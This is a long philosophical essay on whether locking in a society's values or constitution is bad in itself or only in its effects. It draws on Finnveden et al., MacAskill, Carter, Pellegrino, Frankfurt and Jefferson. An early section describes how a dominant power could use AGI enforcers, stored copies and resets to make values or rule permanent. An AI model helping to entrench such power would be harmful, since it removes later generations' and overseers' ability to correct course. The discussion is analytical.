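# Is a Locked-In Future Bad in Itself? Stability, Openness and Expected Value

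## What lock-in is, and the two questions it raises

Writers on ethics and on humanity's long-term future use *lock-in* to mean an event that greatly reduces the number of ways some feature of society could turn out. The feature may be a constitution, a ruling group, a religion or a whole moral outlook. Some of these writers expect people to face a choice about lock-in, perhaps within this century. For example, a decent society might have fair laws and comfortable citizens, none of whom would claim it is the best society possible, and it might have the means to make its arrangements permanent. If it does so, those arrangements can no longer get worse or better. If it leaves them open, later generations may improve or wreck them.

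Many people recoil from permanence here, for reasons that are surprisingly hard to state. They may fear that the society would make its mistakes permanent, or they may think that a future that cannot change is worse for that very reason, even if it contains no mistakes. People often raise these two objections together, but each needs its own argument, and a person can accept either one and reject the other.

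The term "lock-in" has a history in economics. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a paper that models how people's values and AI systems shape each other, draws on the economists Arthur, who showed how early chance events can lock in a system's trajectory, and North, who argued that high transaction costs lock in inefficient institutions. Because of this history, the term suggests that whatever gets locked in is second-rate, but that connotation is no evidence that it always is.

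### What the term covers

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the definition that matters most for the ethical debate. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities that still have a non-trivial probability. Suppose that four forms of government each have a one-in-four chance of prevailing, and that after a war one of them has a 97 per cent chance. The war was a lock-in event, even if that form of government takes another thousand years to spread.

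The probabilities in this definition are those that an observer imagined by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would assign. This observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course, but cannot predict the weather or the exact DNA of future people. People living through a lock-in event know less, so they could miss it. They could also reasonably be 50 per cent confident that an institution is very stable, meaning that the better-informed observer would expect it to last a very long time.

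*Value lock-in* is the kind of lock-in that worries people most. Before it happens, powerful actors could end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside it. The definition covers only those who hold power, so ordinary people could still disagree about values. Finnveden and colleagues count a lock-in even if it isn't permanent, as long as it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is.

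Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* described lock-in differently, as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. But whether a change is impossible depends on who would be making it. If engineers build guardians that dislike a certain change, for example, it is unclear whether the guardians are able to make it. The 2023 definition avoids this puzzle by referring only to what will predictably happen. However, as Finnveden and colleagues admit, it does not distinguish a rash decision to impose someone's current best guess from the settled state of a thoughtful society that remains willing to change its mind but has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to. Anyone who thinks lock-in is bad in itself will probably want to distinguish the two.

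The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of, but he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which is also the title of his 2025 essay for the research organisation Forethought. He uses it for effects that meet three conditions: they could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently, they last in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they change how valuable we should expect the future to be, even the very distant future. He objects that "lock-in" suggests a state nobody can escape. In some of the cases he cares about most, the people in power *could* change their views and remake society, but never will.

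Defining lock-in as a state that persists with high probability does not help much. The mathematical model would be an absorbing state, which a system never leaves once it enters, but applying it requires deciding what counts as the same state. A loose enough description counts a pleasant society that carries on for thousands of years as locked in, while one that is too strict excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, and both results seem wrong. MacAskill also mentions the possibility that either the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after superintelligent AI arrives. The regime might then change dramatically over time in either case, yet which country wins could affect the value of everything that follows. On his reading, lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp line where it begins.

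History also shows no clear line between an open culture and a locked-in one. Schliesser's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical review of MacAskill's 2022 book, quotes the book's comparison of Chinese philosophy to cooling glass. The culture could still take many shapes during the Hundred Schools of Thought, but by the Song dynasty ideological change was much more difficult, though still possible.

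Lock-in can also affect only one feature of the future. If many independent groups set off to settle space in different directions, global coordination may become permanently infeasible, even though each group can still change itself completely. Extinction is the other extreme, since it settles nearly everything about humanity's future at once. Between these extremes, some institutions are stable against only some pressures. Finnveden and colleagues describe one whose values depend only on certain people's decisions, so it would resist every other pressure but change immediately if those people decided it should.

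Lock-in is therefore different from *stasis*, the absence of change. The boom-and-bust society is locked in even though it keeps changing. A society might also keep its customs for ten thousand years without being locked in, because each generation happens to like them.

### Why permanence might become possible

Past rulers have tried and failed to make their regimes or beliefs permanent. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except Aten and put up monuments whose names meant they would last for ever, but after his death the old religion returned and people demolished many of them. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, asks what stopped such people. He calls the opposite of lock-in *dynamism*, meaning that who holds power, or which ideology dominates, changes over decades, centuries or millennia.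 He attributes past dynamism to several causes: leaders age and die, new generations replace old ones, governments have little control over what happens in their territory, droughts and shortages upset their plans, many governments want to improve things rather than preserve them, and societies attack one another.

The case for feasibility is that technology, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), could weaken most of these. Finnveden and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. On MacAskill's account, a dominant power that wanted a constitution to last could train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It could then give that AGI control of the police and the military, or build police and military machines that obey the constitution themselves. It could store copies of the AGI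 in many places, so that no local disaster destroys them all, and reload the original to check whether the working systems have drifted as they learn and change. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

Information is easier to preserve than motivation. If random damage affects each copy independently, the chance that it alters a majority of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. Computation is harder to protect than storage because errors build up from step to step, but error correction is manageable, since it raises the number of operations from *w* to the order of *w* log *w*. Motivation is less certain to survive because a system's goals may change as it learns. To prevent this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequent resets, majority votes among systems with slightly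 different experience and, in the extreme, a ban on any reasoning that might shift the values, which would end progress in philosophy.

Very long lives would remove another source of change. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who do die could still design their successors. If a dictatorship could choose the preferences of future people, it could create subjects who sincerely approve of it, and it would not need informers. A free society could do much the same by accident if it brought up each new generation of designed minds to share its current morality. People might also edit their own minds, for example to become incapable of doubting their faith.

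The remaining source of change is outsiders. A world government would have none, and for that reason MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think its constitution could last an extremely long time. Rival states could be similarly stable if defence became much easier than attack, or if they used AI to make treaties that neither side could break. Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, but he is unsure whether it will endure.

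Another argument does not depend on any particular machine. If a society has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, its chance of still being open after *n* years is 0.999 to the power *n*, which is below 1 per cent after 5,000 years. The yearly chance might fall over time, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that if it becomes permanently very low, society has already stabilised its own openness.

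The economist Robin Hanson doubts most of these claims about lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he observes that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal yet change their values all the time, and that software is also immortal but still rots. He thinks that a takeover by one power with stable values would need a sudden leap in AI ability of a kind he finds implausible, and that even a power that ruled Earth would meet alien competitors in about a billion years. Schliesser objects to the assumption in *AGI and Lock-in* that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the lasting institution and let it defend itself, which he calls a utopian hope for world peace. A reader commenting on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, argues that designed minds and self-modification resemble faster evolution,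 and that actors who lock themselves in will lose to those who can still adapt.

Hanson's examples are of things that nobody resets to a saved original, so they are weak evidence about a system designed to do that. Still, Finnveden and colleagues concede that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation willing to stagnate could manage it. Leaving aside interference by alien civilisations, they also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, but the claim they regard as fairly robust is only that this possibility deserves a probability of at least 20 per cent. Schliesser is right that the agreement is a large assumption, but they make it in a claim about what is feasible, which they distinguish from what is likely. MacAskill adds that a single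 country could lock in its own arrangements and later become dominant, or keep its share of power. The reader's comment applies only while there are rivals to lose to. Permanence over cosmic time remains speculative, but the ethical problem arises for any arrangement that people could make very hard to undo.

### Bad in itself, or bad for what it leads to

Philosophers distinguish the *final value* of a thing, which it has for its own sake, from its *instrumental value*, which it has because of what it leads to. Forethought's *Better Futures* series (2025) gives the example of Alice, who cares about owning books as such, and Bob, who wants books because he finds it useful to be well-read. Alice will end up with far more books, including many that she never opens. People can value openness in either way. Someone who values it only instrumentally will give it up once nothing remains to learn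 or to put right, while someone who values it for its own sake will want to keep it even then.

The first question is whether lock-in has negative final value, meaning that a future is worse simply because it is locked in, leaving aside anything the lock-in causes. This is a question for *axiology*, the theory of which outcomes are better than others, so forecasts cannot settle it.

The second question is how to compare a locked-in future with an open one when only outcomes count. This is usually done by *expected value*, the average of the possible outcomes with each weighted by its probability. Suppose the decent society is worth 70 on some scale if it makes itself permanent, and has an equal chance of ending at 100 or at 30 if it stays open. The open future then has an expected value of 65, so permanence is better. If the chance of the good ending rises to 60 per cent, the open future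 is worth 72 and becomes the better option, even though the nature of permanence hasn't changed.

The answers to the two questions do interact. At the even odds used earlier, the permanent society is worth 70 points and the open one 65. If lock-in is bad in itself by 6 points, the permanent society drops to 64 and the open one is better. If it is bad by only 2 points, the permanent society drops to 68 and is still better. So a person can believe that lock-in is bad in itself and choose it anyway, and knowing that it is bad in itself is of little practical use without knowing how bad it is.

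This sum treats the open future as a lottery whose outcome no one can influence, so it leaves out the chance to learn before choosing, which is what people usually like about openness. That chance has *option value*, the expected gain from deciding later with more knowledge. People may also have options between locking in everything now and never locking in anything. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) treats the timing of irreversible decisions as something people could deliberately change. A future in which people can still learn, choose among many paths and reverse their mistakes is an *option-preserving* one.

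Much change is *undirected change*, which happens without anyone being able to choose or correct its course. A future can therefore keep changing without giving anyone options. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture, which in his view happened because of competitive pressure, without anyone choosing it. *The Choice Transition*, an essay on the forces that shape history, gives a more recent example: a world of nuclear weapons and climate change is hardly what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren.

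Besides full lock-in at a government's discretion and true dynamism, Karnofsky describes a third possible long-run future, in which military competition fills the galaxy with whichever beings are most productive and aggressive. No one imposes that outcome, but it is predictable. Under the 2023 definition, an event that made it nearly certain would be a lock-in event. Anyone arguing for openness therefore has to specify which kind they support, because a world without a central power might still lose its options.

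### What the advocates and critics of stability object to

Finnveden and colleagues give a short, mixed answer on whether highly stable institutions would be desirable. Locking in bad values could be an *existential catastrophe*, which means extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The values might include something repugnant, or they might leave out something worth creating and be too inflexible for anyone to notice. Yet a few things, such as basic human rights, may be worth making predictably true for a very long time, and some stability may be necessary to keep bad values out for good. They think an arrangement could plausibly be good if it were stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They acknowledge that protecting the vote for a million years might require some of the same mechanisms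 as protecting a dogma.

Karnofsky calls lock-in "a scary possibility by default" but allows that certain kinds, such as lock-in of human rights protections, could be good. Other considerations can override a default, so he is not claiming that permanence is always wrong.

Others sound more absolute. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, calls it dangerous to let *any* set of values become permanently entrenched, but its reason is that entrenchment would cut off moral progress and preserve the defects of the present. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with MacAskill, similarly argues against locking in today's best guesses because they may contain errors that nobody can yet see. Schliesser associates value lock-in with "team evil" because most of the long-lasting examples in MacAskill's book are the work of conquerors. This is an objection to the people who have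 locked in values and to their methods.

These all seem to be good reasons to expect lock-in to go badly, and they bear on the second question. They would lose most of their force if a society somehow knew that its values were right and had come by them peacefully. Anyone who still felt that permanence was a loss would then need a different objection to it.

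## Two identical histories, only one of which could have changed

To find an objection to permanence itself, it helps to consider a case in which permanence has no effects. Imagine two societies on planets that never make contact. For ten thousand years their histories are identical, down to every marriage, quarrel and election. Both have fair laws, and their citizens are equally happy. Now and then somebody proposes a new constitution, and the citizens debate it and vote to keep the old one.

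The only difference is a device that the second society's founders secretly built under its parliament. It would have falsified the count if the citizens had ever voted for a new constitution, but they never did, so the device never did anything. We can call the first society open and the second sealed. Is the sealed society's history worse?

The secrecy matters because citizens who knew about the device might have stopped thinking about alternatives, and the two histories would then differ in ways that could matter on any theory. The device also never stopped a reform, good or disastrous, so nobody can object to it or defend it by pointing to what it did. So if the sealed history is worse, the block itself must make it worse.

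### Moore's method of isolation

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test for final value, or whether something is good in itself, which is to imagine that the thing exists entirely alone and ask whether its existence would be good. People often conclude that a thing is valuable for its own sake because they cannot do without it, and the test is meant to catch that mistake. Moore used similar reasoning against Henry Sidgwick, who thought that nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty that no one could ever see. Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds with nobody in them, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and he held that it was rational to prefer the beautiful one. Later in the same book he judged the value of unseen beauty to be negligibly small.

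Openness is hard to value on its own. A world that contained only possible constitutions, with nobody to live under them, would have nothing good about it. Moore counted freedom among the things that may be necessary for anything very good to exist but have no value in themselves.

He also warned against stopping there, because under his principle of *organic unities* the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Something worthless in isolation can therefore improve a whole that contains it. One of his examples is a person who eternally enjoys beautiful scenery and admirable company, none of which is real. Moore thought this universe much worse than one in which the scenery and company existed, partly just because the person's belief was false. On his view, a true belief has little value alone but can add a great deal to the value of an enjoyment.

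The fair test of openness therefore compares two wholes, as the identical histories do: the same lives with and without the block on change. This comparison still ends in a judgement. Moore accepted that nobody can prove what is good in itself, and that the most anyone can do is offer considerations that may persuade another person to agree.

### Why a welfarist sees no difference

*Welfarism* is the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on how well off the individuals in it are. Welfarists can argue that because each person in the sealed society is exactly as well off as their counterpart in the open one, the sealed history is worse for nobody and therefore not worse at all. People who disagree have to say that an outcome can be worse although it is worse for no one, or else find some person whom the device harmed.

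Such a person is not hard to find, because we have assumed only that the citizens are equally *happy*. Suppose well-being consists in getting what one wants, and the citizens want to live in a society they could change. Then the people in the sealed society lack something they want, although they never find out. They are also a little like Moore's deluded enjoyer, since they wrongly believe that a vote for change would take effect. And if self-government is itself part of a good life, they have less of that good.

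A welfarist can therefore reach either verdict. Those who hold that happiness is the only thing that makes a life go well will answer with a plain "no". Those who appeal to desires will condemn the sealed society, but only because of what its citizens happen to want. If the citizens didn't care whether their society could change, the device wouldn't make them worse off, and if they had longed for an unchangeable constitution, it would benefit them without their knowing.

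### Four arguments for the open history

In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview about his work, the political philosopher Ian Carter (2021) sets out a view he has defended since the 1990s. He holds that the freedom to do a particular thing has *specific value*, which comes from what that thing leads to or forms part of. He thinks freedom also has *non-specific value*, meaning that it is valuable as such, apart from what anyone is free to do. If he is right, it makes sense to ask how much freedom a person has overall, and the answer must not depend on how good their options are. A measure that scored people as freer when their options were better would be measuring the worth of the options.

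Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, gives the best case for this position before attacking it. Vasilij and Rose are contented communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow, agrees with the Party and never feels coerced. Rose lives in New York and spends her free time on communist propaganda, though she could have lived in many other ways. Both do what they most want, but many people still judge that Rose has the better life. Two things cannot differ in value unless they differ in some other way, and by stipulation being a communist is the only valuable option either of them has. The remaining difference is that Rose has more options, so the extra value must come from her freedom.

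This looks like the identical-histories case on the scale of a single life, but it supports the open society less than one might expect. Pellegrino separates the claim that freedom has *final* value, which he finds in the philosopher Thomas Hurka, from the claim that it has non-specific *instrumental* value, which Carter has defended at length. On the instrumental claim, freedom is like money, a useful means to ends that we cannot list in advance. The founders therefore have a good reason not to install the device, since they cannot know what their descendants will want to do. But once the sealed history is over and we know that nobody needed the missing option, the instrumental claim gives us no reason to think that history worse.

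Carter measures the freedom of individual persons, so he objects to blocked change only so far as it takes options away from them. He has no objection to a society that merely stays the same. In the open society nearly everyone is content with the constitution, so a lone dissenter couldn't have changed it either. Citizens can change it together, but each has hardly any power to do so alone. The device therefore took away very little freedom, unless we count freedom that people hold jointly.

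The economist Amartya Sen argued that choosing can itself be a valuable part of living. His best-known example compares a person who fasts with a person who starves because there is no food. They may eat the same amount, but the person who fasts chooses not to eat, so a full description of the two lives must include whether food was available. By the same reasoning, keeping a constitution that one could have replaced is different from living under one that nobody could replace. Sen's argument concerns the loss of individual freedom, and more narrowly the loss of choice. If people never consider an alternative, they aren't choosing, so under this argument it makes no difference whether a device would have stopped them. The argument also doesn't support change for its own sake, because a person who fasts every day still makes a choice every day.

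Hurka's 1987 article *Why Value Autonomy?* explains why choosing might matter. Suppose that Anna picks one career from ten and Ben has only that career open to him. Both bring it about that they follow that career, but Anna also brings it about that she does *not* follow the other nine, so more of what is true of her life is her own doing. Hurka regards this sort of agency as good in itself. Similarly, the citizens of the open society bring about both the survival of their constitution and the failure of the rival proposals, whereas in the sealed society those proposals would have failed anyway. The objection is again to lost freedom, and it applies to blocked change only where somebody would otherwise have been rejecting a real alternative. Hurka's argument gives no reason to object to a static society in which people keep turning down real alternatives.

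H. G. Wells wanted societies to change, not just to be able to. In *A Modern Utopia* (1905) he complained that the ideal states imagined before Darwin were perfect and static, with one happy generation following another just like it for ever. A modern utopia, he wrote, "must be not static but kinetic", a hopeful stage in a long ascent. He also disliked barriers, and described the old utopias as damming change back for ever. But removing the barriers would not have satisfied him if nothing then changed, so his complaint counts equally against both societies.

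Testing Wells's view requires a different pair of societies. Both are free to change, but one moves every few centuries between equally good arrangements while the other keeps the same arrangement throughout. If nobody learns from the changes or enjoys the novelty, it is hard to see what the first society gains, except perhaps variety. Wells, however, asked for an ascent, in which the later stages are better than the earlier ones, and their greater value already explains why anyone would want them. The philosopher Franz Brentano thought that moving from worse to better is preferable to the same goods and evils in reverse order, which would give upward change some final value. But this is a reason to favour improvement, and it would count against a society that kept changing for the worse.

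### Ranking sets of options

Economists have tried to make claims of this kind precise by comparing *sets* of options, regardless of which option a person takes. The simplest rule ranks each set by its best element, so a set containing only a good constitution ranks equal to one containing that constitution and ten worse ones. If the citizens of the open society would always choose the best constitution available, and did so, this rule implies, as the welfarist claims, that the device caused no loss.

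Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu took the opposite approach in 1990. They looked for a ranking of finite sets by how much freedom of choice each one offers, and imposed three axioms:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations:* any two sets that contain a single option offer the same freedom.
- *Strict monotonicity:* a set of two different options offers more freedom than a set with only one of them.
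- *Independence:* if an option belongs to neither of two sets, adding it to both leaves their ranking unchanged.

Each axiom looks harmless, but Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one transitive ranking satisfies them all. In that ranking, a set offers at least as much freedom as another if and only if it contains at least as many options.

Three options are enough to show how the proof works. Let *p* be keeping the present constitution, *q* a good reform and *r* a dictatorship. The first axiom implies that {*p*} and {*q*} tie, so by independence {*p*, *r*} and {*q*, *r*} tie as well. Similarly, {*p*} and {*r*} tie, and adding *q* to both gives a tie between {*p*, *q*} and {*q*, *r*}, so all three pairs tie. Strict monotonicity ranks {*p*, *q*} above {*p*}, and hence every pair above every single option. Adding *r* to both sets ranks {*p*, *q*, *r*} above {*p*, *r*}, and hence above every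 pair. The ranking therefore depends only on the number of options, and the same steps extend to larger sets.

Counting options ignores their quality. By this measure, the pair {*q*, *r*}, a good reform and a dictatorship, offers no more freedom than a choice between two dictatorships. Sen objected that three dreadful options would give as much freedom as three splendid ones. Counting also ignores how similar the options are, so a red car and a blue car add as much freedom as a car and a train. Carter argues that the axioms fail to distinguish freedom, choice and freedom of choice. For example, a person with a single option has no choice but is still free to take that option, so whether all one-option sets should rank equally depends on which of the three ideas the ranking is about.

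Pellegrino objects to people who go on to conclude from the theorem that more freedom always makes things better. Someone could deny that and still accept the theorem as a way of counting freedom. Suppose a valuable option is worth 10 points and every option, good or useless, adds 0.1 just for being available. A person with only the valuable option has 10.1 points, and a person with 102 useless options has 10.2. However good the valuable option is, enough useless ones will outscore it. Pellegrino calls this the liberal repugnant conclusion.

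He also objects that the view ranks a slacker who freely wastes his life above a gifted pianist who never had a choice of career. This seems unfair to Carter, who says that both the specific and the non-specific value of freedom matter, and so can let the pianist's achievements outweigh his lack of options. The argument from useless options is harder to answer. A defender could cap the value that extra options add, or follow Matthew Kramer, who weights the amount of freedom by the worth of what it allows. But Carter thinks Kramer's weights bring back the confusion between the two kinds of value.

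A third approach looks for a measure between the best option and the full range. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, describe each option by its scores on several dimensions of welfare, such as nourishment and mobility. At one extreme, which they call instrumental, only the best option in a set counts. At the other, which they call intrinsic, a person is free to reach a given level of well-being only if they can reach *every* combination of scores worth that much, or something at least as good on each dimension. The compromise adds up the value of every combination that some option in the set at least matches:

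Φ(*A*) = ∫ φ(*v*(*a*)) d*a*, taken over all combinations *a* that the set *A* covers.

Here *v* is the value of a combination, and φ is a function that determines how much weight high values get relative to low ones. The example below has two dimensions, each scored from 0 to 10, and *v* is the sum of the two scores.

| Set of options | Best option | Highest level fully covered | Compromise, with φ(*v*) = *v* |
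|---|---|---|---|
| A: (10, 3) | 13 | 3 | 195 |
| B: eight options from (1, 8) to (8, 1) | 9 | 8 | 204 |
| C: (2, 10) and (5, 5) | 12 | 5 | 210 |

(The paper's text gives 7 as the level set B fully covers, but its definition and later calculations give 8.) Each measure ranks a different set first. Squaring the values inside the integral moves A to the top, and taking their square roots puts B narrowly ahead of C. So the mathematics alone can't determine how much a wide range of options is worth. Somebody has to choose φ, and Fayard and colleagues leave how to find out a person's φ to later work.

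Their measure does help compare the two societies, because it gives no credit for an option that another option matches or beats on every dimension. If a person can walk to work, being able to hop there on one leg adds nothing. Likewise, if every constitution the device would have blocked was worse in all respects than the one the citizens had, the measure implies that the block takes nothing from them. If one of the blocked constitutions would have been more equal but less prosperous, the block does take something. Counting options gives the same answer in both cases, which seems wrong.

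Pellegrino's proposal is closer to Moore's. He thinks freedom has no value of its own but *enables* or intensifies the value of other things. Rose's political life is worth more than Vasilij's because she could have lived otherwise, and the slacker's life is worse because he wasted it freely. This view agrees with Carter's that a good society's history is worse if it is sealed, since its citizens' loyalty to their laws is then worth less. The two views disagree about a bad society. If both planets had kept slaves for ten thousand years, any value that freedom adds for its own sake would still count in favour of the open one. Pellegrino's view implies that the open one was worse, because its people could have stopped and didn't. His view of this case seems more convincing, and anyone who accepts it cannot say that a future is always better for having been able to change.

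### Does an unused block matter?

Gerald Dworkin, in his 1982 article *Is More Choice Better than Less?*, argued against the assumption that people are always better off with more options. Choosing takes time and information, and can cause anxiety. Once a person can decide something, others hold them responsible for the result and may press them to decide in a particular way. These burdens are real, but they do not count against the open society here, because both societies go through the same deliberations and feel the same anxieties. The test excludes the instrumental drawbacks of choice as well as the instrumental benefits. Dworkin also suggested that what has value in itself is being recognised as a creature capable of making choices, not the number of options. This does apply here, because the founders who hid the device failed to give their descendants that recognition, and would have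 failed even if the device had broken down on the first day.

A more direct challenge comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1969 article on moral responsibility. Frankfurt imagines a man called Black who wants Jones to do a certain thing. Black watches Jones make up his mind, ready to intervene if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does not intervene. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible for what he did. Frankfurt argues that this is because Black played no part in bringing the action about, and everything would have happened the same way without him.

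Philosophers still argue about whether the example works. Critics ask how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the decision was already determined, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. The device under the parliament avoids this difficulty because it acts only after the vote. The citizens of the sealed society could have voted for change, even though they couldn't have got it.

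Frankfurt's reasoning weakens two of the arguments for the open history. The citizens of the sealed society considered the proposals, rejected them for their own reasons and kept their constitution as a result. If choosing is something people actually do, they chose as much as their counterparts did, and Sen's argument gives less reason to regret that their society was sealed. Hurka's argument is also weaker, because the vote defeated the rival proposals even though they would have failed anyway, just as the person who fires the fatal shot has killed the victim even if a second gunman was waiting.

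It does not follow that the citizens were free, because people can be responsible for what they do without having been free to do otherwise. John Locke noticed this long before Frankfurt. He described a man who is carried asleep into a room, wakes up in company he enjoys and gladly stays, not knowing that somebody has locked the door. The man is not at liberty to leave. Carter recalls a similar case from when he was ten. His father took him to the border between the two German states and explained that the soldier in the tower would shoot him if he walked across the grass and ignored the order to halt. The boy stayed where he was and the soldier did nothing, but it would be perverse to say that the boy was free to walk across.

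List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, build this point into their definition of freedom, which requires the *robust* absence of constraints, so it isn't enough that nothing happens to stand in a person's way. By that definition, the sealed society seems to be less free. The open society may also lack robust freedom if somebody there could install a device whenever they liked. Carter leaves open whether to adopt a conception of freedom on which a constraint must have some real probability to count or one on which its bare possibility is enough.

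The block reduces freedom, but that loss may not be *bad* if nobody wanted what they lost. The German border was terrible because people wanted to cross it, and some died trying. If a guarded line ran through a desert and no one ever approached it or wished to, people would still be unfree to cross it, but the situation would be far less terrible.

Suppose instead that no founders built the device, and that a quirk of the planet's magnetism would have garbled any vote for a new constitution. The citizens have lost the same options. If the sealed history now seems less objectionable, part of the original reaction must have been to the founders' deceit, which raises the separate question of whether one generation has any right to bind another. The remaining objection, to the loss of options itself, looks small, and a person unsure whether there is any such objection would still have to decide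 how much weight to give it. It might be enough to choose between two otherwise equal histories, but nothing in the case suggests that it could outweigh a substantial difference in how well people live.

### A society that could change but never would

The probabilistic definition of lock-in depends only on what a well-informed observer would expect, so we can't yet tell whether the open society in the story of the two planets is locked in. If it had a 40 per cent chance of adopting a new constitution at some point and never did, then only the sealed society was locked in. But the open society's citizens may have been so attached to their laws that, from some early date, the observer would have given change almost no chance. In that case it was locked in too, although nothing prevented it from changing. Installing the device there would not have been a lock-in event, because it would not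 have changed the observer's probabilities.

Most of the arguments for the open history do not count against this attached society. Its citizens keep all the options that Carter would count, and they choose their constitution again whenever someone challenges it, which is what Sen and Hurka ask for. Only Wells would still object, and his objection is to stasis, so he would have to make the same objection to a society that might easily have changed and by luck did not.

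Predictability alone doesn't seem objectionable. A person who could steal from a friend but never would is extremely predictable in that respect, and nobody thinks the friendship is worse for it. We might worry instead about *why* the citizens would never change. They may have considered every serious argument for change and found none convincing. In that case they would presumably change if they met a better one, but none turns up. Or they may be people whom no argument could persuade. In an example from MacAskill's essay for Forethought, someone who can edit their own preferences chooses to want to obey a favourite religious teacher and to want to keep that preference. Nothing outside such a person stops them from changing, yet the preference has much the same effect as the device under the parliament.

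The objection is much stronger when no argument could change the citizens' minds. Part of it may then concern final value, since a conviction that is open to reasons is arguably worth more than one that isn't, even when both are correct. But the more obvious problem is that these citizens would keep their constitution even if it were bad. How much that matters depends on how likely it is to be bad.

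## A constitution that later generations cannot amend

Later citizens of the second society can complain that the founders wronged them by sealing the constitution, because the decision whether to change it belonged to those later citizens. If a quirk of magnetism had sealed it instead, they would have nobody to blame. Someone who makes this complaint can concede that the constitution is excellent, that every generation would do worse by changing it, and that the sealed history is worth exactly as much as the open one.

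The same complaint applies in a milder form to real constitutions. Most are *entrenched* to some degree, meaning that amending them takes more than an ordinary majority. Some also contain an *eternity clause*, which forbids certain amendments. The French and Italian constitutions, for example, forbid amending the republican form of government.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, published as *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation may bind another, a question he believed nobody had yet raised. He started from a premise he thought self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and enjoy its fruits without owning it. When a landowner dies, his heirs or creditors get the land because a law of their society gives it to them, not because he had a natural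 right to dispose of it. If he could burden the land with debts beyond his lifetime, he could use up the income of several generations, and the land would then belong to the dead. Jefferson concluded that a generation cannot do this either, because it has no rights beyond those of its members.

To turn the principle into a number of years, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all come of age at 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could take on a debt for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he set the limit at the point when most of the adults who made a decision have died. He then used the naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths to calculate the population of a society in which that many people were born every year and died at the ages in the table. It would always contain 348,417 people over 21, and half of the adults alive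 at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

One of his examples shows what the limit was meant to prevent. Suppose Louis XV's generation had borrowed money in Genoa to eat and drink, on condition that the lenders would charge no interest for 19 years and 12⅝ per cent a year for ever after. (A 5 per cent loan would cost this much each year if the lenders had added the unpaid interest to the debt for 19 years.) That generation would have spent the money and left its successors to make all the payments.

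Jefferson then applied the same reasoning to politics, arguing that every constitution and law expires after 19 years and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right". He anticipated the reply that people are just as free if they can repeal a law whenever they like. He answered that a power of repeal would be equivalent to automatic expiry only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, and that in practice factions, bribery and unequal representation hinder it.

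The exact figure seems to have little to do with the problem. Somebody who comes of age the day after a vote must live for almost 19 years under a decision she had no part in. On Jefferson's definition, a generation that never died would keep its authority over newcomers for ever. It matters more that later generations cannot change the laws they inherit than that the lawmakers are dead.

### Madison's reply and Paine's attack on Burke

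Madison sent his doubts, many of them practical, on 4 February 1790, in a letter published as *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He worried that a government that had to be renewed every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions and risk leaving the country with no government at all. If ordinary laws lapsed too, most property rights would disappear at each deadline. People would fight over who should own what, and property would lose value as the date approached.

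Madison also disagreed in principle. He argued that the living can claim the earth only in its natural state, and that because they also enjoy improvements the dead made, the dead may attach conditions. Some debts benefit posterity, such as those taken on to repel a conqueror. He thought fairness between generations requires only that the burdens passed on do not exceed the benefits.

His last argument was that people tacitly assent to established laws if they do not object to them. Without tacit assent, he argued, even majority rule would lose its authority, because a majority has no natural right to bind a minority and can do so only if everyone has first agreed to let majorities decide. No vote, including one on a new constitution, would bind young people who had never expressly agreed to this. Each generation therefore needs an inherited procedure before it can decide anything together.

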